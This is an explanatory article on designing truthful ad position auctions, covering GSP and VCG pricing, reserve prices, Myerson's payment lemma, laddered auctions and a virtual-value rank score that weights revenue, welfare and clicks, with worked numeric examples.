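# Truthful ad auctions that balance revenue, welfare and clicks

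## How ad auctions work and how revenue, welfare and clicks are counted

A position auction sells several ad slots on one page, where higher slots draw more clicks. A search engine runs one each time a user enters a query on which advertisers have bid. The auction determines which ads appear, in what order, and how much each advertiser pays if the user clicks. The platform wants revenue, advertisers want customers, and users want ads worth clicking on, or fewer ads. The ranking that raises the most revenue is generally not the best for advertisers or users, so a platform with more than one goal has to decide how much of each to give up for the others. It can build that decision into the score it uses to rank ads.

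Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006) trace the history of the generalized second-price auction in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*. From 1994, websites mostly sold ads at a flat fee per thousand showings and negotiated each contract separately. In 1997 GoTo, which was later renamed Overture and then became part of Yahoo!, began auctioning individual clicks on chosen keywords and charged each advertiser its own bid. Google introduced the generalized second-price rule in 2002. By 2005, auctions under that rule brought in over 98 percent of Google's $6.14 billion revenue.

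### The auction step by step

Suppose n advertisers compete for the slots on a page.

1. Each advertiser i names a bid bᵢ, the most it will pay for one click. The bid stands until the advertiser changes it.
2. A user enters a query. The platform predicts an ad effect wᵢ for each ad, a measure of how likely this ad is to attract a click wherever it stands. Each slot k has a slot effect sₖ, with s₁ > s₂ > s₃ and so on. The probability of a click on ad i in slot k is the product wᵢsₖ.
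3. The platform computes a rank score for each ad from its bid and its ad effect. The highest score gets the first slot, the next highest the second, until the slots or the eligible ads run out.
4. If the user clicks, the advertiser pays a price pᵢ. Without a click it pays nothing.

With s₁ set to 1, the ad effect w is the probability that a user clicks the ad at the top of the page. If w = 0.1, one user in ten clicks the ad there, and one in twenty clicks it in a slot with s = 0.5.

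The score can take many forms. Yahoo! at first ranked ads by bid alone, while Google adopted the product b × w (Roberts, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2013, *Ranking and Tradeoffs in Sponsored Search Auctions*). This product is the revenue the platform would expect from showing the ad once in the top slot if the advertiser paid its full bid.

The model makes two simplifications. First, it splits the click probability into two factors, so a given move down the page reduces every ad's clicks by the same proportion, and an ad's neighbours do not affect its clicks. Edelman and colleagues had no data to test this assumption, but they judged departures from it to be small because both large search engines ignored them. Second, the model gives a click the same value in every slot. To support this, they could point to a 2004 study by Nico Brooks, which found only moderate differences in purchase rates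 between positions.

Write vᵢ for what a click is truly worth to advertiser i, which only the advertiser knows. Its expected utility from slot k is

wᵢsₖ(vᵢ − pᵢ),

the click probability times the profit on a click, and zero if its ad does not appear. An auction is truthful if bidding b = v is at least as good for the advertiser as any other bid, whatever the others bid. Participation is voluntary if an advertiser that bids its true value never expects a loss from taking part. Truthfulness lets the platform read the values off the bids, which it needs if it wants to rank by anything that depends on them. Voluntary participation limits what it can charge.

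### The second-price idea

Suppose equally attractive ads compete for one slot, and the platform gives it to the highest bidder and charges the second-highest bid. One advertiser values a click at $10. If the highest rival bid is $7, any bid above $7 wins at a price of $7, so bidding $10 earns the same $3 profit per click as bidding $8 or $50, while bidding below $7 forgoes that profit. If the highest rival bid is $12, winning would lose the advertiser $2 per click, and bidding $10 avoids that loss. The advertiser's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, so it gains nothing by misstating its value.

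By the same logic, when ads differ in ad effect and the score is b × w, the winner pays its critical bid, the lowest bid with which it would still have won. This equals b₂w₂/w₁, where 1 marks the winner and 2 the runner-up. If the winner's ad is twice as attractive as the runner-up's, the winner pays half the runner-up's bid. Google's *About Ad Rank*, a help page for advertisers, likewise says that higher-quality ads often cost less per click.

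Selling several slots is harder. Edelman and colleagues use an example with two slots that draw 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and three equally attractive advertisers whose values per click are $10, $4 and $2. Under Overture's original rule, where everyone paid their own bid, the second advertiser would bid $2.01 to be sure of a slot. The first would answer with $2.02, the second would go to $2.03 to take the top slot, and so on. The bids would never settle, and advertisers spent money on software to revise them faster than their rivals could.

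The second-price auction extends to this setting in two ways. One is the generalized second-price auction (GSP), which Google introduced. Each winner pays, per click, the lowest bid that would keep its slot. If ads are ranked by b × w and numbered by slot, the price per click in slot k is bₖ₊₁wₖ₊₁/wₖ. If all three advertisers in the example bid their values, the prices per click are $4 and $2, and the hourly payments are $800 and $200.

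The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction (VCG) ranks the ads in the same way but charges each winner the loss that its presence causes to the others. If the ad in slot k left, every ad below it would move up one place, so its expected payment per page view is

Σ bⱼwⱼ(sⱼ₋₁ − sⱼ), summed over all j > k,

with a slot effect of zero below the last slot. In the example the first advertiser's presence costs the second 100 clicks worth $4 each and the third 100 clicks worth $2 each, so it pays $600. The second advertiser pays $200, as before.

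VCG is truthful, but GSP is not. Edelman and colleagues illustrate this by changing the second slot's clicks from 100 to 199 in their example. Under GSP, the first advertiser earns (10 − 4) × 200 = $1,200 an hour if it bids its value. If it bids $3 instead, it drops to the second slot, loses one click, and earns (10 − 2) × 199 = $1,592. Under VCG, the top slot would cost it $402 in total, for a profit of $1,598, which is $6 more than it would earn by dropping to the second slot.

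For any given bids, GSP charges at least as much as VCG, but it doesn't necessarily earn more, because it gives advertisers a reason to bid less than a click is worth to them. Edelman and colleagues, and Varian (2005) in *Position Auctions*, both found that GSP has an equilibrium in which every advertiser gets the same slot and makes the same payment as under VCG. VCG is also easier to run than its formula suggests, because the platform can charge click by click, without forecasting how many clicks each slot will draw, as *Online Ad Auctions* describes. In the original example, the platform would bill the first advertiser $4 for each click on its own ad and credit it $2 for each click on the second, for a total of $800 − $200 = $600. Rankings don't have to maximize the value of the clicks for the auction to be truthful. Payments of the kind that the economist Roger Myerson worked out in 1981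 make it truthful for a much wider class of rankings.

### Reserve prices

A platform need not fill every slot. It can set a reserve price, the minimum an ad must meet to appear. A per-click reserve r excludes every ad whose bid b is below r, while a per-impression reserve ρ excludes every ad for which b × w is below ρ.

Per-click and per-impression reserves can admit different ads. Suppose ad A bids b = $1.00 with w = 0.02, and ad B bids b = $0.30 with w = 0.10. A per-click reserve of $0.50 admits only A. The products b × w are $0.02 for A and $0.03 for B, so a per-impression reserve of $0.025 admits only B. A per-impression reserve of ρ is equivalent to a minimum bid of ρ/w, which is higher for less attractive ads.

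A reserve also sets a minimum price. Varian reports that on Google pages with unsold slots, the bottom ad paid a reserve price, then 5 cents. According to Google's *Ad Rank thresholds*, the company now sets the minimum separately in each auction. The minimum is higher for low-quality ads and for better positions, and it varies with the user's location and device and the topic of the search. If only one ad is eligible, it pays this minimum, so an ad can be expensive even without competitors.

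### Counting revenue, welfare and clicks

Let xᵢ be the slot effect that ad i ends up with, or zero if it does not appear, so that wᵢxᵢ is its probability of a click. The three measures are then

- revenue = E[Σ wᵢxᵢpᵢ]
- welfare = E[Σ wᵢxᵢvᵢ]
- click yield = E[Σ wᵢxᵢ]

where the sums run over all advertisers and E is the average over the values that advertisers might turn out to have. The platform fixes its rules before it knows those values, so it can only aim at averages.

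*Optimising Trade-offs Among Stakeholders in Ad Auctions* (Bachrach, Ceppi and colleagues, 2014) uses revenue to represent the platform's interest, welfare to represent the advertisers' and click yield to represent the users'. However, ads that trick people into clicking also raise click yield. The paper also tracks impression yield, the expected number of ads shown, on the assumption that users would rather not see useless ads.

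The example with 200 and 100 clicks shows how the measures move (figures per hour, all advertisers bidding their values):

| Auction | Revenue | Welfare | Advertisers' profit | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSP | $1,000 | $2,400 | $1,400 | 300 |
| VCG | $800 | $2,400 | $1,600 | 300 |
| VCG with a $6 per-click reserve | $1,200 | $2,000 | $800 | 200 |

GSP and VCG show the same ads in the same order here, so welfare is the same although the advertisers keep $200 more under VCG. Welfare counts the full value of the clicks, including the part that advertisers hand over to the platform. Their profit is welfare minus revenue. The name is therefore a little misleading when welfare stands for the advertisers' side, and it matters once a platform puts weights on the measures. With weight α on revenue and β on welfare,

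α × revenue + β × welfare = (α + β) × revenue + β × profit.

As long as α is not negative, a dollar of advertisers' profit never counts for more than a dollar of revenue, however large β is. Bachrach and colleagues defend the choice of welfare by arguing that it measures the total value the platform creates, which in the long run determines whether the platform can attract participants with other options.

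The reserve of $6 raises revenue but lowers welfare and clicks. Only the first advertiser meets it, and pays $6 for each of its 200 clicks. Compared with plain VCG, the platform gains $400, the advertisers lose $800 between them, and users click on 100 fewer ads. The platform gains only because the highest value, $10, is above the reserve. If the highest value had been $5.50, no ads would have been shown and the platform would have earned nothing.

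### Why a platform would give up revenue

Even a platform that cares only about its own long-run revenue has to keep its advertisers and users. Bachrach and colleagues point out that a search engine competes for advertisers with other search engines and other outlets, and that it sells the attention of searchers, who can also leave. Showing more ads, or worse ones, may raise revenue now but reduce the attention it can sell later.

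Adding an advertiser can raise revenue more than optimizing the auction. In *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, Bulow and Klemperer (1996) showed that a seller earns more on average from a plain ascending auction with N + 1 bidders and no reserve price than from the best possible mechanism with N bidders. In their simplest case, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller facing one bidder does best by asking for 0.5, which the bidder accepts half the time, for an average revenue of 0.25. With two bidders and no reserve, the price is the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3. The ideal reserve would raise that average to 5/12, but adding a third bidder raises it to 1/2 without a reserve.

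The result requires that all bidders' values come from the same distribution, and that this distribution satisfy a regularity condition, which the common ones do. The extra bidder's value must also be at least as high as the seller's own. One extra bidder is enough when a single item is for sale, but K identical items take K extra bidders. K are also enough for a page with K slots and equally attractive ads, because such a page amounts to a series of simpler sales. The clicks that slot 1 gets beyond those of slot 2 go to one winner, the clicks that slot 2 gets beyond those of slot 3 go to two winners, and so on. Roughgarden, Talgam-Cohen and Yan, in *Robust Auctions for Revenue via Enhanced Competition*, take theorems of this type as a reason to make bidder participation a first-order concern, perhaps even at the expense of sophisticated pricing.

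The theorem doesn't explain where the extra bidder comes from. The working paper *Does a Seller Really Want Another Bidder?* makes this its main complaint, since a potential bidder has to be persuaded that competing is worth the trouble. Bulow and Klemperer set the matter aside in a footnote, which says that the effect of a reserve price on entry depends on how bidders enter. If they must decide all at once whether to pay the cost of entering, a reserve price may keep some of them out. If they arrive one after another, a higher reserve can bring more of them in, because an early bidder then has a harder time scaring off the rest with a high opening bid.

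The theorem shows that losing advertisers can be costly, but not how many a platform would lose by charging more. It also doesn't cover users, and the argument about them rests on the fact that they can search elsewhere. The closest thing to a quantitative answer that Bachrach and colleagues cite is a 2013 analysis by Philippe Jehiel and Laurent Lamy, in which the number of bidders depends on the auction's terms. Applied to search advertising, the analysis implies that platforms should keep a reserve price but set it lower than they would if bidders had nowhere else to go.

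## Why a rank score that rises with the bid can be made truthful

A platform that wants to rank ads by something other than VCG's b × w can use Myerson's lemma to determine whether any payments would make its ranking truthful, and what those payments are. Such payments exist as long as the ranking is monotone, meaning that a higher bid never lowers the bidder's expected clicks. Ranking by a score that rises with the bid is monotone because a higher score can only move an ad up the page.

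### The lemma

Take one advertiser and hold everyone else's bids fixed. Let A(b) be the probability of a click on its ad if it bids b (the product wx in the earlier notation), and let P(b) be its expected payment per page view. Its price per click is P(b)/A(b). If a click is worth v to the advertiser, a bid of b gives it an expected utility of vA(b) − P(b).

Myerson proved the lemma for the sale of a single item. In 2001 Archer and Tardos, in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, extended it to any setting in which a single secret number describes each participant. Their participants are machines that incur a secret cost per unit of work, so their curve slopes the other way: a machine that announces a higher cost must get less work. Wilkens and Sivan (2012), in *Single-Call Mechanisms*, state the version for bids, which has two parts:

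- Truthful payments exist if and only if, for every advertiser and whatever the others bid, A(b) never falls as b rises.
- The payments are then P(b) = h + b·A(b) − ∫₀ᵇ A(u) du, where h may depend on the other advertisers' bids but not on b.

The term h is a fee or rebate that the advertiser cannot influence. An advertiser with a value of zero would lose h by taking part, so voluntary participation rules out a positive h. If h were negative, the platform would sometimes pay advertisers to bid. Setting h to zero avoids both problems, and an ad that gets no clicks then costs nothing.

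### Why clicks must not fall as the bid rises

Suppose a badly designed score gave an ad a click probability of 0.10 at a bid of $2 but only 0.06 at a bid of $3. An advertiser that values a click at $3 would then gain 0.04 × $3 = $0.12 worth of clicks per page view by bidding $2, so the platform would have to charge at least $0.12 more at the lower bid to keep it truthful. An advertiser that values a click at $2 would lose only 0.04 × $2 = $0.08 worth of clicks by bidding $3, so it would bid truthfully only if the lower bid cost at most $0.08 more. No payments can meet both conditions, so this score can't be made truthful.

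The general argument is the same. Take two possible values x < y. Truthfulness requires that an advertiser with value y doesn't gain by bidding x, and that one with value x doesn't gain by bidding y:

yA(y) − P(y) ≥ yA(x) − P(x)

xA(x) − P(x) ≥ xA(y) − P(y)

Rearranging these gives

x(A(y) − A(x)) ≤ P(y) − P(x) ≤ y(A(y) − A(x)).

Since x is less than y, the left end can be no larger than the right end only if A(y) is at least A(x). This proves the "only if" half of the lemma without assuming anything about the shape of the curve.

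The same inequality determines the payments. When a bid rises from x to y, the extra payment must lie between x times and y times the increase in click probability. If the click probability jumps at a bid c, both bounds approach c times the jump as x and y close in on c from either side, so the extra payment must equal c times the jump. Where the click probability is constant, the payment is too. The lecture notes for the University of Bonn's *Algorithmic Game Theory* derive the total payment by adding up the jumps in payment between zero and the actual bid.

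Many presentations use calculus instead, dividing the inequality by y − x, taking the limit to get P′(z) = z·A′(z), and integrating by parts. Apt and Heering (2022), in *Characterization of Incentive Compatible Single-Parameter Mechanisms Revisited*, point out that this can fail when the curve has jumps, as it does in an ad auction. If A jumps from 0 to 1 at a bid of ½, its slope is zero everywhere else, so integrating z·A′(z) gives a payment of 0 instead of the correct ½.

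Apt and Heering prove that the payments are unique without using integration. Suppose two payment rules both make the same allocation truthful. By the inequality, the increase in payment from x to y lies in the same range under both rules. That range is (y − x)(A(y) − A(x)) wide, so the gap between the two rules can change by at most this amount. The amount is zero on a flat stretch of the curve, and at a jump it shrinks to zero as x and y approach the jump from either side. The gap is therefore the same at every bid, so the rules can differ only in h. This argument is enough for curves with finitely many jumps in any bounded range, which covers every auction with a fixed number of slots. Apt and Heering extend the result to all monotone curves with more advanced tools from real analysis.

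### Why the payments work

On a graph with the bid on the horizontal axis and the click probability on the vertical axis, the curve A rises from left to right. A rectangle from the origin, b wide and A(b) tall, has area b·A(b), which is what the clicks are worth to an advertiser whose value is b. The curve divides this rectangle into two parts. The area under the curve is the integral in the formula, which the advertiser keeps as profit, and the area above the curve is the payment. Brown University's course notes *Myerson’s Payment Characterization* (2025) describe the payment as the area to the left of the curve, which is the same region.

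We can divide the payment area into thin horizontal strips. Each strip represents a small increase in click probability, and its length is the lowest bid that would have won that increase. The advertiser pays that bid per click for the increase. Bidding above its value therefore adds clicks that cost more than they are worth to it, and bidding below its value gives up clicks that would have cost less than they are worth.

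The algebra confirms this. With value v and bid b, the advertiser's utility under the formula is

(v − b)·A(b) + ∫₀ᵇ A(u) du,

which equals ∫₀ᵛ A(u) du if it bids truthfully. Bidding too high therefore costs it

(b − v)·A(b) − ∫ᵥᵇ A(u) du.

Bidding b when its value is v costs an advertiser (b − v)·A(b) less the integral of A from v to b if the bid is too high. This loss cannot be negative, because A is never higher than A(b) between v and b. Bidding too low costs it the integral of A from b to v, less (v − b)·A(b), which cannot be negative either, because A is never lower than A(b) between b and v. Neither loss becomes negative whatever the other advertisers bid, so truthful bidding is best whatever they do.

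### Prices for slots

On a page with K slots the curve is a staircase. Let cₖ be the ad's critical bid for slot k, the lowest bid with which it would get slot k or a better one. As the bid rises from zero, the ad enters the last slot at the lowest critical bid and then moves up one step at a time. Moving from slot j + 1 to slot j adds w(sⱼ − sⱼ₊₁) to its click probability. The Myerson payment for an ad in slot k is therefore

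Pₖ = Σ cⱼ·w(sⱼ − sⱼ₊₁), summed over j from k to K,

with a slot effect of zero below the last slot. Dividing by the click probability wsₖ gives the price per click:

pₖ = Σ cⱼ(sⱼ − sⱼ₊₁)/sₖ, summed over j from k to K.

The price per click is an average of the critical bids for the ad's own slot and every slot below it, each weighted by the extra clicks the ad gets by moving up to that slot from the one below. This average never exceeds cₖ, the critical bid for the ad's own slot, so it never exceeds the bid. GSP charges cₖ for every click, including those the ad would have received in a lower slot.

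In the earlier example, where the slots get 200 and 100 clicks an hour and the advertisers' values are $10, $4 and $2, the first advertiser's critical bids are $4 for the top slot and $2 for the second. It pays $4 for half of its clicks and $2 for the other half, an average of $3 per click, the same as under VCG.

*Characterizing Optimal Adword Auctions* (Iyengar and Kumar, 2006) shows that, given the rivals' bids, a truthful auction is equivalent to quoting each advertiser a price per click for every slot and letting it choose. The advertiser would choose the slot that the auction gives it. The first advertiser's prices would be $3 for the top slot and $2 for the second. With a value of $10, it earns $1,400 an hour in the top slot and $800 in the second. With a value of $4, its critical bid, it would earn $200 in either. With a value of $3, it would prefer the second slot. An advertiser's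 own bid doesn't change the prices it is quoted, so it gains nothing by misstating its value.

The result holds even when the click probability doesn't split into an ad effect and a slot effect. Each ad can have its own click probability for every slot, as long as that probability never rises further down the page. These probabilities then replace the products ws in the formulas.

### Prices for other scores

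Let gᵢ(b) be the rank score that ad i gets with a bid of b, and suppose it rises with b. Ad i gets slot k or better if its score beats the k-th highest score among its rivals, Sₖ. Its critical bid is the bid at which the two scores are equal:

cₖ = gᵢ⁻¹(Sₖ).

To find an ad's price, the platform uses the ad's own score function to convert each rival score back into a bid, then puts these bids into the staircase formula. When ad i is in slot k, Sₖ is the score of the ad just below it. If the platform sets a minimum score, an ad has to beat the larger of the minimum and the rival score.

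For the score b × w the conversion means dividing by w, which gives the familiar b₂w₂/w₁. Now suppose the platform adds a quality term q, so that the score is wb + q. The critical bid becomes

cₖ = (Sₖ − q)/w,

the rival's score less the ad's own quality term, divided by its own ad effect. If q alone is larger than the rival's score, this is negative. Bids start at zero, so the critical bid is then zero, and the ad gets the clicks of that step free.

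Here is an example with two slots, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.5:

| Ad | Bid | Ad effect w | Quality term q | Score | Slot | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1 | $2.25 |
| B | $4.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.45 | 2 | $2.00 |
| C | $1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | none | – |

Ad A's critical bid is (0.45 − 0.10)/0.10 = $3.50 for the top slot and (0.20 − 0.10)/0.10 = $1.00 for the second. It would get half of its top-slot clicks in the second slot anyway, so it pays $1.00 for each of those and $3.50 for each of the rest, an average of $2.25. If a click is worth $5 to the advertiser, it earns 0.10 × (5 − 2.25) = $0.275 per page view. If it bid low enough to fall to the second slot, it would earn 0.05 × (5 − 1) = $0.20. Under GSP it would pay $3.50 per click in the top slot and earn $0.15, so it would do better to bid less and take the second slot.

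Without its quality term, A would pay $3.25 per click. The quality term q lowers each of an ad's critical bids by q/w, which is $1 here, as long as the critical bids stay above zero. The same q would lower the critical bids of an ad with w = 0.01 by $10 per click, so a fixed bonus per showing gives the largest discount per click to ads that users seldom click. If the platform puts the bonus inside the product instead, as in w(b + γ), every ad's critical bids fall by the same γ per click.

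A score can be nonlinear in the bid. Bachrach and colleagues build theirs partly from the virtual value, which is the advertiser's value less a correction for private information and can curve as the value rises. They assume that the virtual value never falls as the value rises, and they give no goal a negative weight, so the score never falls either and Myerson payments make the auction truthful. If the score is flat over a range of bids, ties are possible, and the tie-breaking rule determines which end of the range is the critical bid.

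### The laddered auction

Aggarwal, Goel and Motwani (2006), in *Truthful Auctions for Pricing Search Keywords*, worked out these payments for ads ranked by bid times a fixed weight. Setting every weight to 1 gives Overture's ranking, and setting each weight to the ad's click probability in the top slot gives Google's. They call their design the laddered auction because each price builds on the one below. An ad pays what it would have paid one slot lower for the clicks it would have received there. For each additional click, it pays its critical bid, the lowest bid that would keep its current slot.

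Their example has three slots and four advertisers. The last column gives the GSP price for the same bids.

| Advertiser | Weight | Bid | Score | Slot | Laddered price | GSP price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 25 | 1,500 | 1 | 13.5 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 16 | 800 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| D | 40 | 15 | 600 | none | – | – |

Advertiser A's click probabilities in the three slots are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.18. Its critical bids are 1,200/60 = 20, 800/60 = 13.3 and 600/60 = 10. It pays 0.10 × 20 + 0.12 × 13.3 + 0.18 × 10 = 5.4 per page view, or 5.4/0.40 = 13.5 per click. A pays less per click than B despite its better slot, mainly because its higher weight lowers its critical bids.

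Aggarwal and colleagues also proved that the laddered auction is the only truthful auction that produces its ranking, provided that losing advertisers pay nothing. A platform that wants more revenue from truthful bids therefore has to change which ads it shows or their order, for instance by setting a reserve price.

When click probabilities split into an ad effect and a slot effect, the laddered auction is a version of VCG that gives some advertisers' values more weight than others'. Aggarwal and colleagues show that without that split, some weighted rankings have no VCG counterpart. They also give an example in which VCG ignores bids. Ad A has a click probability of 0.8 in both slots, while ad B has 0.15 in the first slot and 0.10 in the second. VCG always puts A in the second slot, however much its advertiser bids, because A loses no clicks there. The researchers doubt that A's advertiser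 would accept this if it had bid more than B's, although in their model it loses nothing.

### Allocations that are not simple rankings

Some platforms choose whole page layouts rather than sort a list. If a platform picks the layout with the highest total value of clicks from a menu that doesn't depend on the bids, the allocation is also monotone. When one advertiser raises its bid and the platform switches to another layout, the new layout must give that advertiser at least as many clicks, since only its bid has changed.

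Monotonicity can fail if the platform maximizes something other than what it delivers. *A Truthful-in-Expectation 2-Approximation for Pair-Specific Cascade Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives an example in which exactly maximizing a restricted form of welfare is not monotone. The paper's auction restores monotonicity by choosing from a fixed menu of lotteries over sets of ads to maximize the expected welfare it delivers. Because the choice is a lottery, the auction is truthful on average over the random draws.

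If an AI model composes the ad itself, monotonicity may hold only approximately. In *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026), several advertisers share a banner made by an image generator, and an advertiser's share only roughly increases with its bid. The paper computes Myerson payments numerically and measures how much an advertiser could gain by misstating its value. With one rival's bid fixed at 0.3, the gain stayed below 4 percent at all nine values tested, but it could be larger against other rivals.

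Payments also take more work to compute in such auctions, because they depend on what the advertiser would have received at lower bids. In a simple ranking, the platform can work this out from the rivals' scores. For more general assignments of n ads to m slots, Iyengar and Kumar give an algorithm that finds all the prices in a number of steps proportional to n²m². If the platform can run its allocation only once, it can use a randomized method by Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, which occasionally alters a bid at random and charges payments that are correct on average. But Wilkens and Sivan show that the less often this method alters bids, the larger its occasional extreme payments have to be.

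### What the score may depend on

The weights and quality terms in a score can depend on anything except the ad's own bid. They can use the ad's text, landing page and past clicks, the user's query, or even a random number. The lemma assumes they stay constant as the bid varies, so the price formulas fail if the bid changes them.

A rank score can accidentally fall as the bid rises if the platform's click prediction, w, uses the bid as an input. Suppose w is 0.10 at a bid of $2 and 0.06 at a bid of $3. The score b × w then falls from 0.20 to 0.18, and no payments can make the ranking truthful. If w instead rises to 0.12 at a bid of $3, the score rises with the bid, but the usual price formula, which divides the rival's score by w, no longer makes the auction truthful. Against a rival score of 0.15, the advertiser pays 0.15/0.10 = $1.50 per click if it bids $2 and 0.15/0.12 = $1.25 if it bids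 $3, so it gains by overbidding. The platform could still find the true critical bid by accounting for how w changes with the bid, but it is easier to keep the bid out of the prediction.

The number of slots must not depend on the bids in this way either. Aggarwal and colleagues warn that their auction stops being truthful if the platform picks the number of slots that earns the most at laddered prices. In the example with 200 and 100 clicks, suppose the first and third advertisers bid $10 and $2, and the second values a click at $5. If the second advertiser bids $5, the platform earns $1,000 an hour from selling only the top slot and $900 from selling both, so the second advertiser gets nothing. If it bids $3.99, the platform earns $798 from one slot and $799 from two, so it sells both, and the second advertiser gains (5 − 2) × 100 = $300 an hour.

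Past bids raise a further difficulty because they affect which ads users saw, and therefore what the platform has learned about those ads. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili, 2025) studies an Android app store that sells one sponsored slot per search and charges for each install. In each auction, before using the bids, the store draws each app's quality score at random from its current beliefs about the app's install rate. This randomness does not undermine truthfulness, since for any given draw a higher bid raises the app's rank score.

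Truthful bidding is provably optimal if the quality score does not depend on the current bid and advertisers care only about the current auction. Without the second condition, an advertiser might overbid to build up a record, or let a rival win so that the store revises the rival's score. The vast majority of advertisers were estimated to put no weight on future profits.

### A payment in the wrong units

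An auction whose score rises with the bid is truthful only if the platform also charges the right amount. *When Privacy Moves ML-Mediated Decisions On Device* (Sarkar, 2026) examines an auction that runs on users' devices to protect their privacy. The score is the bid times a multiplier, which combines the ad's relevance and quality with a pacing rate that slows a campaign's spending. This score rises with the bid, so some payment rule would make the auction truthful. But the software charges the winner the runner-up's score plus one, without converting that score back into a bid.

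In Sarkar's counterexample, an advertiser has a value of 800 and a multiplier of 0.4. Its rival bids 1,000 and scores 400. A truthful bid of 800 scores 320 and loses, but a bid of 1,100 scores 440 and wins. The advertiser then pays 401 and makes a profit of 399.

The critical bid is 400/0.4 = 1,000. If the advertiser had to pay that after winning, it would be 200 worse off, so it could do no better than bid 800 and lose the auction. The rival's score of 400 looks low only because the multiplier has already reduced it.

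Under the faulty rule, an advertiser wants to win whenever its value exceeds the rival's score plus one. Sarkar shows that its best bid is therefore (v − 1)/m, or 1,997.5 in the example. That bid gives it a score of v − 1, whatever its multiplier. If all advertisers bid this way, the auction ranks ads by value alone, and relevance and pacing no longer affect the order.

Sarkar simulated the auction with 36 campaigns on 50 devices. When devices received updated spending data one time step late, at least one bidder could have profited by lying in 98.23 percent of the auctions with two or more bidders. The simulated values are synthetic, but the high share is unsurprising. In this software, the relevance and quality factor never exceeds 0.8 and pacing can only lower the multiplier further. Scores are therefore well below bids, and a losing advertiser's value is often above the winner's score.

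To repair the rule, Sarkar divides the runner-up's score by the winner's multiplier, subject to a reserve price. The ranking stays the same for any set of bids, and each auction becomes truthful given the current multipliers. This does not make a whole campaign truthful, because today's bid affects the campaign's spending, which affects later pacing rates.

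## Turning a weighted objective into a rank score

Myerson payments make any ranking truthful if its score rises with the bid, so a platform can pick the score that best serves its goals. Suppose it has settled on a weight for each goal and wants to maximize the average of

α × revenue + β × welfare + γ × clicks.

Here α and β are plain numbers, while γ is an amount of money per click. Bachrach and colleagues prove that the platform should rank ads by w·ψ(b), where

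ψ(b) = αφ(b) + βb + γ

and φ is the virtual value, and that it should show no ad whose score is negative. The welfare and click terms are easy to explain. Most of the work is in the revenue term.

### Why a payment cannot go straight into the score

An ad in a slot with effect s adds wsv to welfare and ws to clicks, whichever other ads are on the page. What it adds to revenue depends on the other bids. Take three ads competing for two slots with effects 1 and 0.5:

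| Ad | Value per click v | Ad effect w | w × v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

VCG ranks by b × w, so B gets the top slot, C gets the second, and B pays 0.39 per click. If C's advertiser bid 0.5 instead of 0.7, A would take the second slot and B's price would fall to 0.33. B's bid and ad effect are the same in both cases, so no formula using only those two numbers can give its payment. A score that included the payment would also be circular, because payments depend on the ranking rule.

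Substituting the bid for the payment doesn't work either. The score would become w(αb + βb + γ), so raising α would have the same effect as raising β. A platform that cared only about revenue would run the welfare-maximizing auction without a reserve price.

### Virtual values

Although an ad's own bid doesn't determine its payment in a particular auction, it does determine what the ad contributes to revenue on average. Let F(v) be the probability that the advertiser's value is v or less, and let f(v) be the density of that distribution. The virtual value is

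φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

The simplest case is a single advertiser that can buy one click at a posted price p. It buys with probability 1 − F(p), so average revenue is p(1 − F(p)). If the platform lowers the price by a small ε, it gains about f(p)·ε sales at price p but loses ε on each of the 1 − F(p) sales it would have made anyway. The net gain per extra sale is p − (1 − F(p))/f(p), which is φ(p). Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, identify this as a monopolist's marginal revenue, with the probability of a sale in place of the quantity sold. The term after the minus sign is the discount the platform must give advertisers with higher values to sell to one with value p.

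Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, proved the general result for the sale of a single object, and the same argument covers clicks. Hold the other bids fixed, and let A(v) again be the advertiser's click probability. Its payment is vA(v) − ∫₀ᵛ A(u) du, which averages

E[P] = ∫ vA(v)f(v) dv − ∫ (∫₀ᵛ A(u) du) f(v) dv

over the values the advertiser might have. The double integral counts A(u) once for every value above u, and the probability of such a value is 1 − F(u). It therefore equals ∫ A(u)(1 − F(u)) du, and

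E[P] = ∫ A(v)[v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)]f(v) dv = E[A(v)φ(v)].

This is true whatever the others bid, so it is also true on average over their bids. Adding up all the advertisers gives

revenue = E[Σ wᵢxᵢφᵢ(vᵢ)].

The payments have dropped out, and revenue now has the same form as welfare, with φ in place of v.

The two sides are equal only on average. If values are uniform on [0, 1], then F(v) = v, f(v) = 1 and φ(v) = 2v − 1. A lone advertiser facing a price of 0.5 pays 0.5 whether its value is 0.6 or 0.9, but its virtual value is 0.2 at the first value and 0.8 at the second. Over all values from 0.5 to 1, the virtual value averages 0.5, which is the price. For values below 0.5, the virtual value is negative. Selling to those advertisers would require a lower price, and the platform would lose more on those with higher values than it gained.

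Each advertiser's value can have its own distribution. In an example from Bulow and Roberts, one bidder's value for an item is uniform between $0 and $10, and the other's is uniform between $10 and $30. Their virtual values are 2v − 10 and 2v − 30. In an ordinary ascending auction, the stronger bidder always wins and pays $5 on average. A minimum bid of $15 raises average revenue to $11.25. Selling to the bidder with the higher virtual value, and to neither if both are negative, raises it further, to about $12.08. This auction sometimes sells to the bidder with the lower value. If the values are $8 and $17, the virtual values are $6 and $4, so the weaker bidder wins and pays $7. The stronger bidder must beat the weaker one's value by at least $10 to win, and it pays more when it does.

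### Deriving the score

With revenue in this form, the three goals add up term by term:

E[Σ wᵢxᵢ(αφᵢ(vᵢ) + βvᵢ + γ)] = E[Σ wᵢψᵢ(vᵢ)xᵢ].

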